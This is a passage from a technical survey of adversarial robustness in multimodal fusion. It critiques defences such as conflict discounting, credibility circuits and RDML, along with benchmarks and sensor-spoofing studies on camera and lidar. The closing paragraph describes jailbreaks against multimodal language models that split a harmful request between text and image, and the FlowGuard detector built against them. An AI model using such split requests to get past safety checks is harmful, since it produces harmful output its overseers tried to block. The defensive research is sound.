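Bezirganyan and colleagues bring the conflict degree into the fusion step. They give each stream a reliability $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which falls as the stream conflicts with more of the others. The method then moves part of the stream's belief into uncertainty before averaging:

$$b_k' = \eta\, b_k, \qquad u' = 1 - \eta + \eta u.$$

A simple version of $\eta$ is the product of $1 - c$ over all the other streams. (The published method has an extra setting that reduces the effect of mild conflicts.) In the running example, each honest stream conflicts with one other stream and gets $\eta \approx 0.53$, while the attacked stream conflicts with two and gets $\eta \approx 0.28$. The discount cuts each honest stream's evidence from 3 to 0.93 and the attacked stream's from 198 to 0.76. The right class now wins, with total evidence of 1.85 against 0.76, and the fused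 uncertainty of 0.70 is a sign that something is wrong.

Discounting works because it limits each stream's confidence. A stream with reliability $\eta$ has uncertainty of at least $1 - \eta$, so its evidence cannot exceed $K\eta/(1-\eta)$. In this example, the right class keeps more than twice the evidence of the wrong one, however much belief the attacked stream puts in the wrong class.

With only one honest stream, both streams get the same discount and the wrong class still wins, by 2.19 to 0.93. But the fused uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.56, which signals the conflict. Bezirganyan and colleagues accept this limit, since one cannot tell from two conflicting streams alone which is reliable. They report that their uncertainty separates conflicting inputs from ordinary ones better than earlier methods do, but this result measures detection rather than accuracy under attack.

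Test-time evidence filtering uses uncertainty instead of conflict to suppress noisy streams, which should have an uncertainty of 1 but still produce some evidence. For each stream, the designer measures uncertainty on clean validation examples and sets a limit that about 95% of them stay below. If a stream exceeds its limit at test time, the filter multiplies its evidence by a small factor such as 0.05. The method requires no retraining and suits random noise, which tends to raise uncertainty.

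The filter could make a confident attack worse. An attacked stream with an uncertainty of 0.01 passes any reasonable limit, so it keeps all its evidence. If the unattacked streams usually have uncertainties below 0.35, an uncertainty of 0.4 puts them over the limit, and the filter cuts their evidence from 3 to 0.15 each.

### Credibility as influence on the prediction

Credibility scores start from the fused prediction. Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, define the credibility of stream $j$ as the change in the prediction when the fusion layer leaves that stream out:

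$$C_j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid p_1,\dots,p_M)\,\big\|\,P(Y \mid p_1,\dots,p_M \text{ without } p_j)\big).$$

Here $p_j$ is the set of class probabilities from stream $j$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Most fusion networks cannot simply leave a stream out. Sidheekh and colleagues therefore use a probabilistic circuit, a network of weighted sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution and can remove any variable exactly. One version of their method averages the streams' predictions, weighting each by its share of the total credibility.

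The score measures influence, and an attacked stream can have a lot of it. In the running example, each honest stream gives the right class a probability of 0.8, and the attacked stream gives it 0.005. With a simple fusion rule that multiplies the streams' probabilities and rescales them, removing the attacked stream changes the prediction by 2.36. Removing an honest stream changes it by only 0.05, because the other honest stream gives the same probabilities. The attacked stream therefore receives 96% of the credibility. A trained circuit need not behave this way, but the definition doesn't rule it out.

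Sidheekh and colleagues also prove that a stream's expected credibility is at least the negative of its conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the stream is given the others. This bound does not support their conclusion that cleaner streams always receive more credibility. Under the theorem's assumptions, the entropy cannot be negative, so the bound is never above zero, and credibility is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never below zero anyway.

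In their experiments, a stream's credibility fell when they mixed random noise into its predictions. But they trained the circuit on the noisy predictions, so it could learn in advance that the stream was uninformative. It could not learn this in advance if an attack appeared only at test time.

*Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) lets credibility depend on the input. In its system, C²MF, a second network uses the embeddings of all the streams to set the circuit's weights for each example. The system can therefore learn to rely less on the camera when the picture is dark, but it loses the older circuit's ability to handle a missing stream.

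To test it, Tenali and colleagues built a benchmark in which they replaced one stream with data from another class, but only for certain classes. In the version with written and spoken digits, they replaced pictures of 1, 5 and 8 and recordings of 0, 6 and 7, in 70% of the training examples for those classes. The table gives test accuracy for model versions that use the circuit's prediction directly, with separately trained stream classifiers.

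| Share of affected classes swapped in testing | Digits, fixed circuit | Digits, C²MF | Indoor scenes, fixed circuit | Indoor scenes, C²MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| 50% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 70.1% | 99.0% | 49.1% | 64.2% |

Tenali and colleagues also measured how often a method gives more credibility to the clean stream than to the swapped one. This score fell as the share of swapped examples rose, but C²MF with credibility-weighted averaging scored highest at every share tested. The fixed version often gave the picture less credibility when the sound was the swapped stream. That is consistent with its accuracy of about 70% when every affected example is swapped, since a system that always relied on the sound would fail on three digits out of ten.

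But the benchmark contains a shortcut, because a model that detects a swapped picture can narrow the digit to 1, 5 or 8. Such a shortcut would explain why C²MF's accuracy on indoor scenes, where the colour image or depth map is swapped, rises from 55.9% to 64.2% as the corruption increases. With joint training, its accuracy on digits also rises, from 99.2% to 99.6%. Tenali and colleagues suggest that the extra corruption acts as a regulariser on the scenes, but corruption added at test time cannot regularise a model that has already been trained. They acknowledge that their corruptions are synthetic and tied to classes, a pattern that an attacker has no reason to follow.

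A follow-up paper, *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026), applies the same score to a language model prompted to answer as an expert in medicine, physics or computer science. On multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, credibility weighting got 66.54% right, the same as a weighted mean with fixed weights. The experts disagreed because their prompts differed, and the test involved no corruption or attack.

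### One random stream under attack

Wang and colleagues tested evidential fusion against PGD. For each example, they attacked one randomly chosen stream, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack changed extracted features, so the limit isn't comparable to the same limit on pixels. In PIE, a set of 680 photographs of 68 people, the three streams are brightness values, local texture patterns and the outputs of edge-detecting filters.

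Under attack, ECML's accuracy on PIE fell from 93.68% to 41.62%, while its stated uncertainty became clearly lower than on clean data. A user relying on that uncertainty would have trusted the network more when it was wrong more often. This result would be expected from the evidence formulas if the attack adds evidence for a wrong class.

The next table also includes a variant from *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) that adds a stream made by joining all the others end to end. The last row is RDML, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose.

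| Method | PIE, clean | PIE, attacked | Scene, clean | Scene, attacked | Fashion, clean | Fashion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 91.9% | 17.8% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 95.4% | 31.3% |
| Dempster's rule, extra joined stream | 93.8% | 40.3% | 71.6% | 13.5% | 96.2% | 74.9% |
| ECML | 93.7% | 41.6% | 73.2% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 18.3% |
| RDML | 97.8% | 89.0% | 74.4% | 48.7% | 99.0% | 91.2% |

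Under attack, averaging the evidence does better than Dempster's rule on PIE but worse on the photographs of places (Scene) and clothes (Fashion), so ECML's advantage under noise and swaps does not reliably carry over to attacks. The PIE figures are also imprecise, because the test set has only 136 photographs and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points for ECML under attack.

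### How RDML cleans a stream before fusion

RDML tries to repair each stream before Dempster's rule combines them. In a first stage, Wang and colleagues train a small evidence extractor for every stream on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. The loss rewards correct classification and penalises differences between the streams' predictions. They then freeze the extractors and train the rest of the system on newly attacked examples. Each stream passes through these steps:

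1. The frozen extractor reads the stream's features and outputs evidence for each class.
2. A small network turns this evidence into a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature. A high value marks the feature as probably clean.
3. The mask splits the features $x$ into a "clean" part $x \odot m$ and an "adversarial" part $x \odot (1-m)$, where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature.
4. A repair network transforms the adversarial part and adds the result to the clean part.
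5. The frozen extractor reads the repaired features, and a second small network uses its output to give each feature a weight.
6. A final extractor, which starts as a copy of the frozen one, turns the weighted features into evidence.

Dempster's rule then fuses the evidence from all the streams. Unlike the odd-one-out layer, RDML does not compare the streams before fusing them, except during training, through the penalty for differing predictions. If an attack gets through the repair steps and produces strong evidence for a wrong class, Dempster's rule is as vulnerable to it as before.

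Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by removing it.

| Version of RDML, one stream attacked | PIE | Scene | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.0% | 48.7% | 87.3% |
| Without the pretrained extractor | 51.6% | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| Without the mask | 5.4% | 46.1% | 11.3% |
| Without the repair network | 82.8% | 41.6% | 84.3% |
| Without the feature weights | 87.8% | 48.2% | 86.1% |
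| Without the penalty for differing predictions | 86.5% | 47.5% | 86.8% |

Removing the penalty lowers the score by at most 2.5 points, so most of the robustness comes from treating each stream separately. The mask appears essential on the PIE and Leaves datasets but hardly matters on Scene. Without the mask, the score on PIE is 5.4%, far below the 41.6% of undefended ECML. Removing one part of a defence should not normally make it worse than no defence, so training may have failed in that version.

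Some of the adversarially trained competitors probably failed in training too.

| Method, one stream attacked | PIE | Scene | Leaves | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule with joined stream, adversarially trained | 1.5% | 42.7% | 79.4% | 20.4% |
| ECML, ordinary training | 41.6% | 6.7% | 54.4% | 18.3% |
| ECML, adversarially trained | 7.5% | 33.0% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| RDML | 89.0% | 48.7% | 87.3% | 91.2% |

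PIE contains 68 people, so random guessing would be right 1.5% of the time. The first method scored the same 1.5% after adversarial training, so readers can learn little from this baseline about what adversarial training can achieve. RDML's lead is smaller where the training worked. On Fashion, adversarial training alone raised ECML from 18.3% to 90.7%, half a point below RDML.

### Whether the attack was strong enough

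Wang and colleagues do not say that they adapted the attack to each defence. RDML's mask comes from a Gumbel-softmax with a low temperature of 0.1, so it can stall PGD just as a hard choice of expert can. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many draws of the random noise and replace the mask with a smoother version, but Wang and colleagues describe neither step.

When Wang and colleagues raised the limit on the change from 8/255 (about 0.03) to 0.1, RDML's accuracy on PIE rose from 88.97% to 94.26%. This is a warning sign, because an attacker with a larger limit can still make any smaller change, so a worst-case attack on the same network can never become less effective. The rise is more likely due to PGD missing damaging changes than to the pretraining, which they credit. The comparison is weaker evidence if they retrained RDML for each limit, because the two figures would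 then describe different networks.

Choosing the stream at random also weakens the attack. A real attacker who could reach any one of the streams would try each and keep the most damaging result, so RDML's 88.97% is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy against such an attacker. ECML would still collapse under a stronger attack, which could only lower its 41.62% further.

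## What happens when two streams are perturbed together

A stronger attacker could change two streams at once. Yang and colleagues leave this case to future work and say it would require scaling up both their fusion layer and its training. The case is difficult because, under the $2f+1$ rule, agreement among three streams can correct for one wrong stream but not two.

The damage depends on whether both perturbed streams support the same wrong answer. In a coordinated attack they do, for example when the colour image and the stereo depth map both wrongly indicate an empty road. In an uncoordinated attack, the streams have different errors.

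### Two streams that agree on the wrong answer

Each expert in the odd-one-out layer omits at most one stream, so when two of the three streams are attacked, every expert reads at least one attacked stream. In the earlier example, where each expert averages the scores it reads, suppose the attacker pushes the camera and stereo-depth scores to −8 while the lidar-depth score stays at 1.

| Expert | Reads | Score |
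|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | lidar depth, stereo depth | −3.5 |
| $e_2$ | camera, stereo depth | −8 |
| $e_3$ | camera, lidar depth | −3.5 |
| $e_4$ | all three | −5 |

All four scores are negative, so the detector misses the car whatever weights the odd-one-out network assigns. The weights are also likely to be bad, because the clean lidar stream is now the odd one out. If the network assigns 0.85 to $e_2$, which omits the lidar, and 0.05 to each of the others, the output is −7.4, compared with −5 for a plain average.

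If both attacked streams have a score of $s$ and the weights stay the same, the output is

$$0.933\,s + \frac{1}{15}.$$

This formula swaps the weights in the one for an attack on a single stream, $0.933 + s/15$. A single attacked stream had to fall below −14 to hide the car, but two attacked streams each have to fall only below about −0.07. Under plain averaging they would each have to fall below −0.5, so in this example the layer makes the joint attack easier than it would be with no defence.

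Real experts are trained networks and may do better than averages. But their training never includes two streams attacked at once, and none of the odd-one-out network's four possible outputs covers that case. Even if the network detected traces of the attack in both streams, it could at best move all the weight to $e_1$ and $e_3$, which still gives −3.5.

Robust aggregation rules fail in the same way. The median of 1, $x$ and $x$ is $x$, however large $x$ is. Two bad streams out of three exceed the median's breakdown point of one half, so none of its guarantees apply. The geometric median also lands on any point that two of the three embeddings share, because moving a distance $d$ away from that point adds $2d$ to the total distance and saves at most $d$. The adapted version of Krum selects the closest pair of embeddings, which is the attacked pair.

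In a hard vote, the attacked pair wins by two to one, unless the weights let the clean stream decide alone.

Under evidential fusion, an attacker who perturbs only one stream has to make it very confident in the wrong class, but ordinary confidence is enough when two perturbed streams agree. Suppose three streams each have evidence of 3, two for the wrong class and one for the right class. Dempster's rule adds an extra term when streams agree, so the wrong class gets 3 + 3 + 9/2 = 10.5 and the right class gets 3.

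The conflict discount of Bezirganyan and colleagues handled one very confident attacked stream well, but with two it penalises the clean stream. If each attacked stream has a belief of 0.99 in the wrong class and the clean stream has a belief of 0.6 in the right one, the clean stream conflicts with two others and keeps a reliability of 0.28. Each attacked stream conflicts with one other and keeps 0.53. After discounting, the wrong class scores 4.38 and the right class 0.40. The fused uncertainty is 0.56, lower than the 0.70 in the example with one attacked stream, where the fused answer was right. Credibility weighting does no better with the same numbers and the simple rule that multiplies probabilities. It gives the clean stream less than 1% of the credibility, because removing that stream barely changes the prediction.

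### Attacked streams that disagree

Two streams perturbed towards different errors do not form a majority. If three classifiers predict three different kitchen verbs, for example, the vote is tied. A tie doesn't give the right answer, but it lets the system detect that something is wrong.

When two of three streams are perturbed, the median still returns the clean value if the errors happen to lie on opposite sides of it. For example, the median of −50, 1 and 70 is the clean value, 1, but the median of 1, 50 and 70 is 50. If each error is large and equally likely to be positive or negative, the median returns the clean value in about half of an embedding's coordinates.

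The geometric median can do worse, because it stays at the clean embedding only if the two errors point at least 120 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. If both attacked embeddings lie 100 units from the clean one in perpendicular directions, the geometric median moves about 30 units. The odd-one-out layer benefits least from the attacks being uncoordinated, because every expert still receives an attacked stream.

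An attacker may coordinate the errors in two streams without planning to. With only two classes, such as "car" and "no car", two streams that are both wrong must agree, because there is only one wrong answer. With more classes, an attacker who runs PGD on both streams together follows the gradient of a single loss, which favours changes that reinforce each other. Uncoordinated errors seem more likely when separate faults occur by chance, or when someone prepares an attack on each stream without access to the complete network.

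The most systematic evidence on uncoordinated errors comes from OMD-Bench, a benchmark with no attacker. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that accept video, sound and text, including versions of Gemini and Qwen. In each example, all three streams first present the same subject, such as a barking dog, and a question asks for a fact about it. The researchers then replaced one, two or three streams with clear material about other subjects. They drew each replacement separately from the 26 remaining subjects, so two replacements have the same subject only about once in 26 cases.

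People could identify the subject from any one stream about 93% to 95% of the time, so no stream was much more informative than the others. The models could choose one of four answers or abstain. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy on the half of the benchmark with AI-generated video and sound.

| Streams replaced | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Sound | 89.3% |
| Video | 83.9% |
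| Text | 70.5% |
| Video and sound | 79.6% |
| Sound and text | 68.7% |
| Video and text | 36.4% |
| All three | 52.6% (nearly always by abstaining) |

These models do not follow the majority of streams. They were 70.5% accurate when only the text was wrong and the video and sound agreed against it, but 79.6% accurate when only the text was right and both other streams contradicted it. Al Nazi and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on text and rarely checked whether the streams agreed.

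The results with two streams replaced also depend on the list of answers. The list contains the answer for the original subject and for only three of the 26 others, so most replaced streams support none of the options, which shows the model which stream to believe. When the researchers removed the list and tested two Qwen models, accuracy with two replaced streams fell to between 3% and 9%. Without the list, the three streams support three incompatible answers, and the model has little evidence of which stream is the original.

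The benchmark is not adversarial, because nobody optimised the replacements to mislead the models. An attacker could make two replacements match every time. None of the models is known to use the fusion methods covered here, so the results show how ordinary models handle conflicting streams. They do not measure how well a median or an odd-one-out network would do.

### Measured attacks on several streams

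Sun and Sun (2020) attacked an undefended network that recognises a 3D object from twelve pictures, taken every 30 degrees around it (*Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*). The network extracts features from each picture and keeps the largest value of each feature across the twelve. It classified 94.5% of objects correctly on clean data.

| Pictures under attack | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
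| Any one | at most 1.0 points |
| Seven chosen for their effect | 20 points or more |
| All twelve | about 62 points |

This network withstood an attack on one stream far better than the three-stream networks of Yang and colleagues. Eleven clean pictures of the same object provide a lot of redundancy. Taking the largest value of each feature may also help, since an attack on one picture can raise that value but cannot lower it much if the feature is also high in another picture.

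However, the attack was probably weak. Repeating small steps up to 100 times did no more damage than a single large step, although repetition normally makes an attack much stronger. Even networks that read only one picture classified a quarter to a third of objects correctly under attack. A stronger attack on one picture might therefore lower accuracy by more than a point.

In the same experiments, Sun and Sun perturbed each picture by attacking a separate network that read only that picture. When they fed all twelve perturbed pictures to the complete network, accuracy fell by 28 to 31 points. The drop doubled when they computed the perturbations on the complete network instead. Some of the difference must come from the attacker's better knowledge of the target, but some may come from perturbations that work together.

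When a network has only two streams, an attack on both leaves neither clean. In *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, Ma (2026) trained networks to predict whether the price of gold would rise or fall the next day. One stream is an image of a price chart and the other is an image of a grid of technical indicators, both made from the same 15 days of trading. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 when every prediction is wrong. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

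| Network | No attack | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Small, late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |
| Larger, late fusion | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

In the small networks, attacking both streams together lowers the score by roughly the sum of the separate losses. With late fusion, the separate attacks lower the score by 0.150 and 0.037, and the joint attack by 0.193. With early fusion, the separate losses are 0.193 and 0.183, and the joint loss is 0.406. This resembles the linear model of Kim and Ghosh, in which the attack on each source reduces the margin separately. In the larger network, attacking the indicators alone already made essentially every prediction wrong, so attacking the chart as well could do no further damage.

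The clean scores are barely better than guessing, even though Ma kept only days on which the price moved by at least 0.6%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how losses in score combine than of how much a good model would lose.

RDML is a defended network that tries to repair each stream separately before fusion. Wang and colleagues tested it on MSRC, a set of 210 photographs in seven classes, using five sets of image features as the streams. With one random stream under attack, RDML classified 89.0% correctly and undefended ECML 80.0%. As more streams were attacked, every method lost accuracy, but RDML stayed ahead. Wang and colleagues plot this decline without stating the figures. The comparison is also imprecise because the test set has only 42 photographs, so each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

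RDML's uncertainty stayed close to its clean level when a few streams were attacked and rose as more were attacked, which makes it a better warning than ECML's. The earlier doubts about whether the attack on RDML was strong enough apply here too.

Neither RDML nor ordinary adversarial training needs most streams to be clean at test time. The sentiment networks that Zhang and colleagues trained adversarially still classified 56% to 64% of examples correctly when every stream was attacked. Hardening each stream can therefore reduce the damage from a joint attack even when comparing the streams cannot help.

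### Whether streams fail independently

Two of the three streams in the car detector of Yang and colleagues come from cameras, so anything that misleads both cameras could make the lidar the odd one out. This possibility weakens the case for defending against only one attacked stream, which depends on sensors seldom failing together.

A rare shared cause can produce more joint failures than chance does. Suppose each of three streams fails independently on 1% of inputs. At least two then fail together on about 0.03%. If a shared cause also makes two of them fail on 0.1% of inputs, joint failures become more than four times as common, although the shared cause is ten times rarer than the failure of any one stream. Independence also assumes that failures are accidental, whereas an attacker who knows that the system tolerates one bad stream has a reason to look for a way to perturb two.

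Research on physical attacks has found such shared causes. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes one study in which a single physical object misled both camera and lidar, and another that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once. Using different types of sensor therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

The streams also depend on shared timing. According to the same survey, delaying the lidar by one frame lowered a fusion detector's average precision by 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames lowered a tracking score by 73%. Each sensor's data may be accurate, but the streams come from different moments. A consistency check might detect the conflict, but removing the stream that looks odd would not correct the delay.

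Khan and Hasan tested a detector on camera and lidar data that contained the same false object. In April 2026 they reported results for 400 recorded KITTI scenes, half with a false car and half with a false pedestrian. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 false objects, or 85.5%. It accepted 88% of the cars, with a mean confidence of 0.75, and 83% of the pedestrians, with a mean confidence of 0.56.

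The experiment emulated the sensor outputs on a computer and involved no physical attack, so real noise and timing errors could lower the success rate. Khan and Hasan also report no comparison in which only one sensor's data were false, so the 85.5% does not measure how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. The final detection network, PointPillars, was designed for lidar data and might have detected many of the objects from the lidar data alone. But a check that only compared the objects' positions in the camera and lidar data would presumably have passed them, since those positions were designed to match.

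### Defences against more than one bad stream

The most direct extension of the odd-one-out layer is to add experts that omit more streams. To cover every set of up to $f$ bad streams among $k$, the layer needs

$$\sum_{i=0}^{f} \binom{k}{i}$$

experts. For up to two of five streams this is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16, namely one expert that reads everything, five that omit one stream and ten that omit two. When $k = 2f+1$, the sum equals $4^f$.

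| Streams | Bad streams covered | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 3 | 64 |
| 9 | 4 | 256 |

Training computation grows at the same rate. With five streams, one pass of the existing algorithm over every case would need 15 attacks per example, or 150 gradient computations with ten-step attacks, compared with 30 for the three-stream layer. Only one training input in 16 would be clean, so the network would be even more likely to flag clean data as perturbed. A design that needs less computation might estimate a separate probability for each stream and use one fusion network trained to work with any subset of streams, which would need five outputs instead of 16.

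A three-stream layer could also have three experts that each read only one stream, for a total of seven experts. Choosing among them would be difficult, because trusting one stream over two would require evidence other than agreement between streams, such as traces of the attack.

Adding streams lets a majority vote withstand more attacks, but only if the new streams do not share the weaknesses of the old ones. A colour image, a stereo depth map and a lidar depth map may count as only two independent sources if the same disturbance can corrupt both the colour image and the stereo depth map. With one vote per source, any disagreement would then be a tie. Adding radar would make a majority possible, but adding another camera might not. An object that affects camera, lidar and radar together would still defeat the vote.

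A system needs less redundancy to abstain than to correct an error. If it answers only when all three streams agree, two attacked streams cannot force a wrong answer as long as the third is right. However, an attacker who controls one stream can make the system abstain every time, which may itself be dangerous in a moving car.

Requiring unanimity also makes the system abstain often on clean data when the streams are weak. With the single-stream accuracies that Yang and colleagues report for film reviews, and assuming independent errors, all three classifiers would agree on only about 34% of clean reviews, and about 91% of those answers would be correct. The system would abstain much less often on driving scenes, where each stream is nearly sufficient on its own.

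Current multimodal models do not abstain at the right times on their own. In OMD-Bench, human annotators judged abstention correct in about 98% of cases with all three streams replaced and in 1% to 2% of cases with two replaced. On the AI-generated half, Gemini 2.0 abstained in 81% of cases with three streams replaced and 44% with two, while VideoLLaMA2 abstained in 15% and 5%. Confidence did not track accuracy well either. When two streams were wrong, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its mean confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

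A system can also compare more than the final answer. Two streams that both report a car may still disagree about its position, size or speed, so a coordinated attacker has to match more details. In multimodal language models, a detector called FlowGuard compares the model's predictions from text alone, from the image alone and from both. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlowGuard cut the success rate of unseen attacks from over 90% to under 15%. These attacks try to make the model produce harmful output, sometimes by splitting a request between text and image so that each looks harmless. Yeon and colleagues note that text and image can agree closely both in harmless inputs and in attacks that combine the two. FlowGuard therefore also measures how strongly each stream influences the joint prediction, and whether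 combining them makes the model more or less certain.
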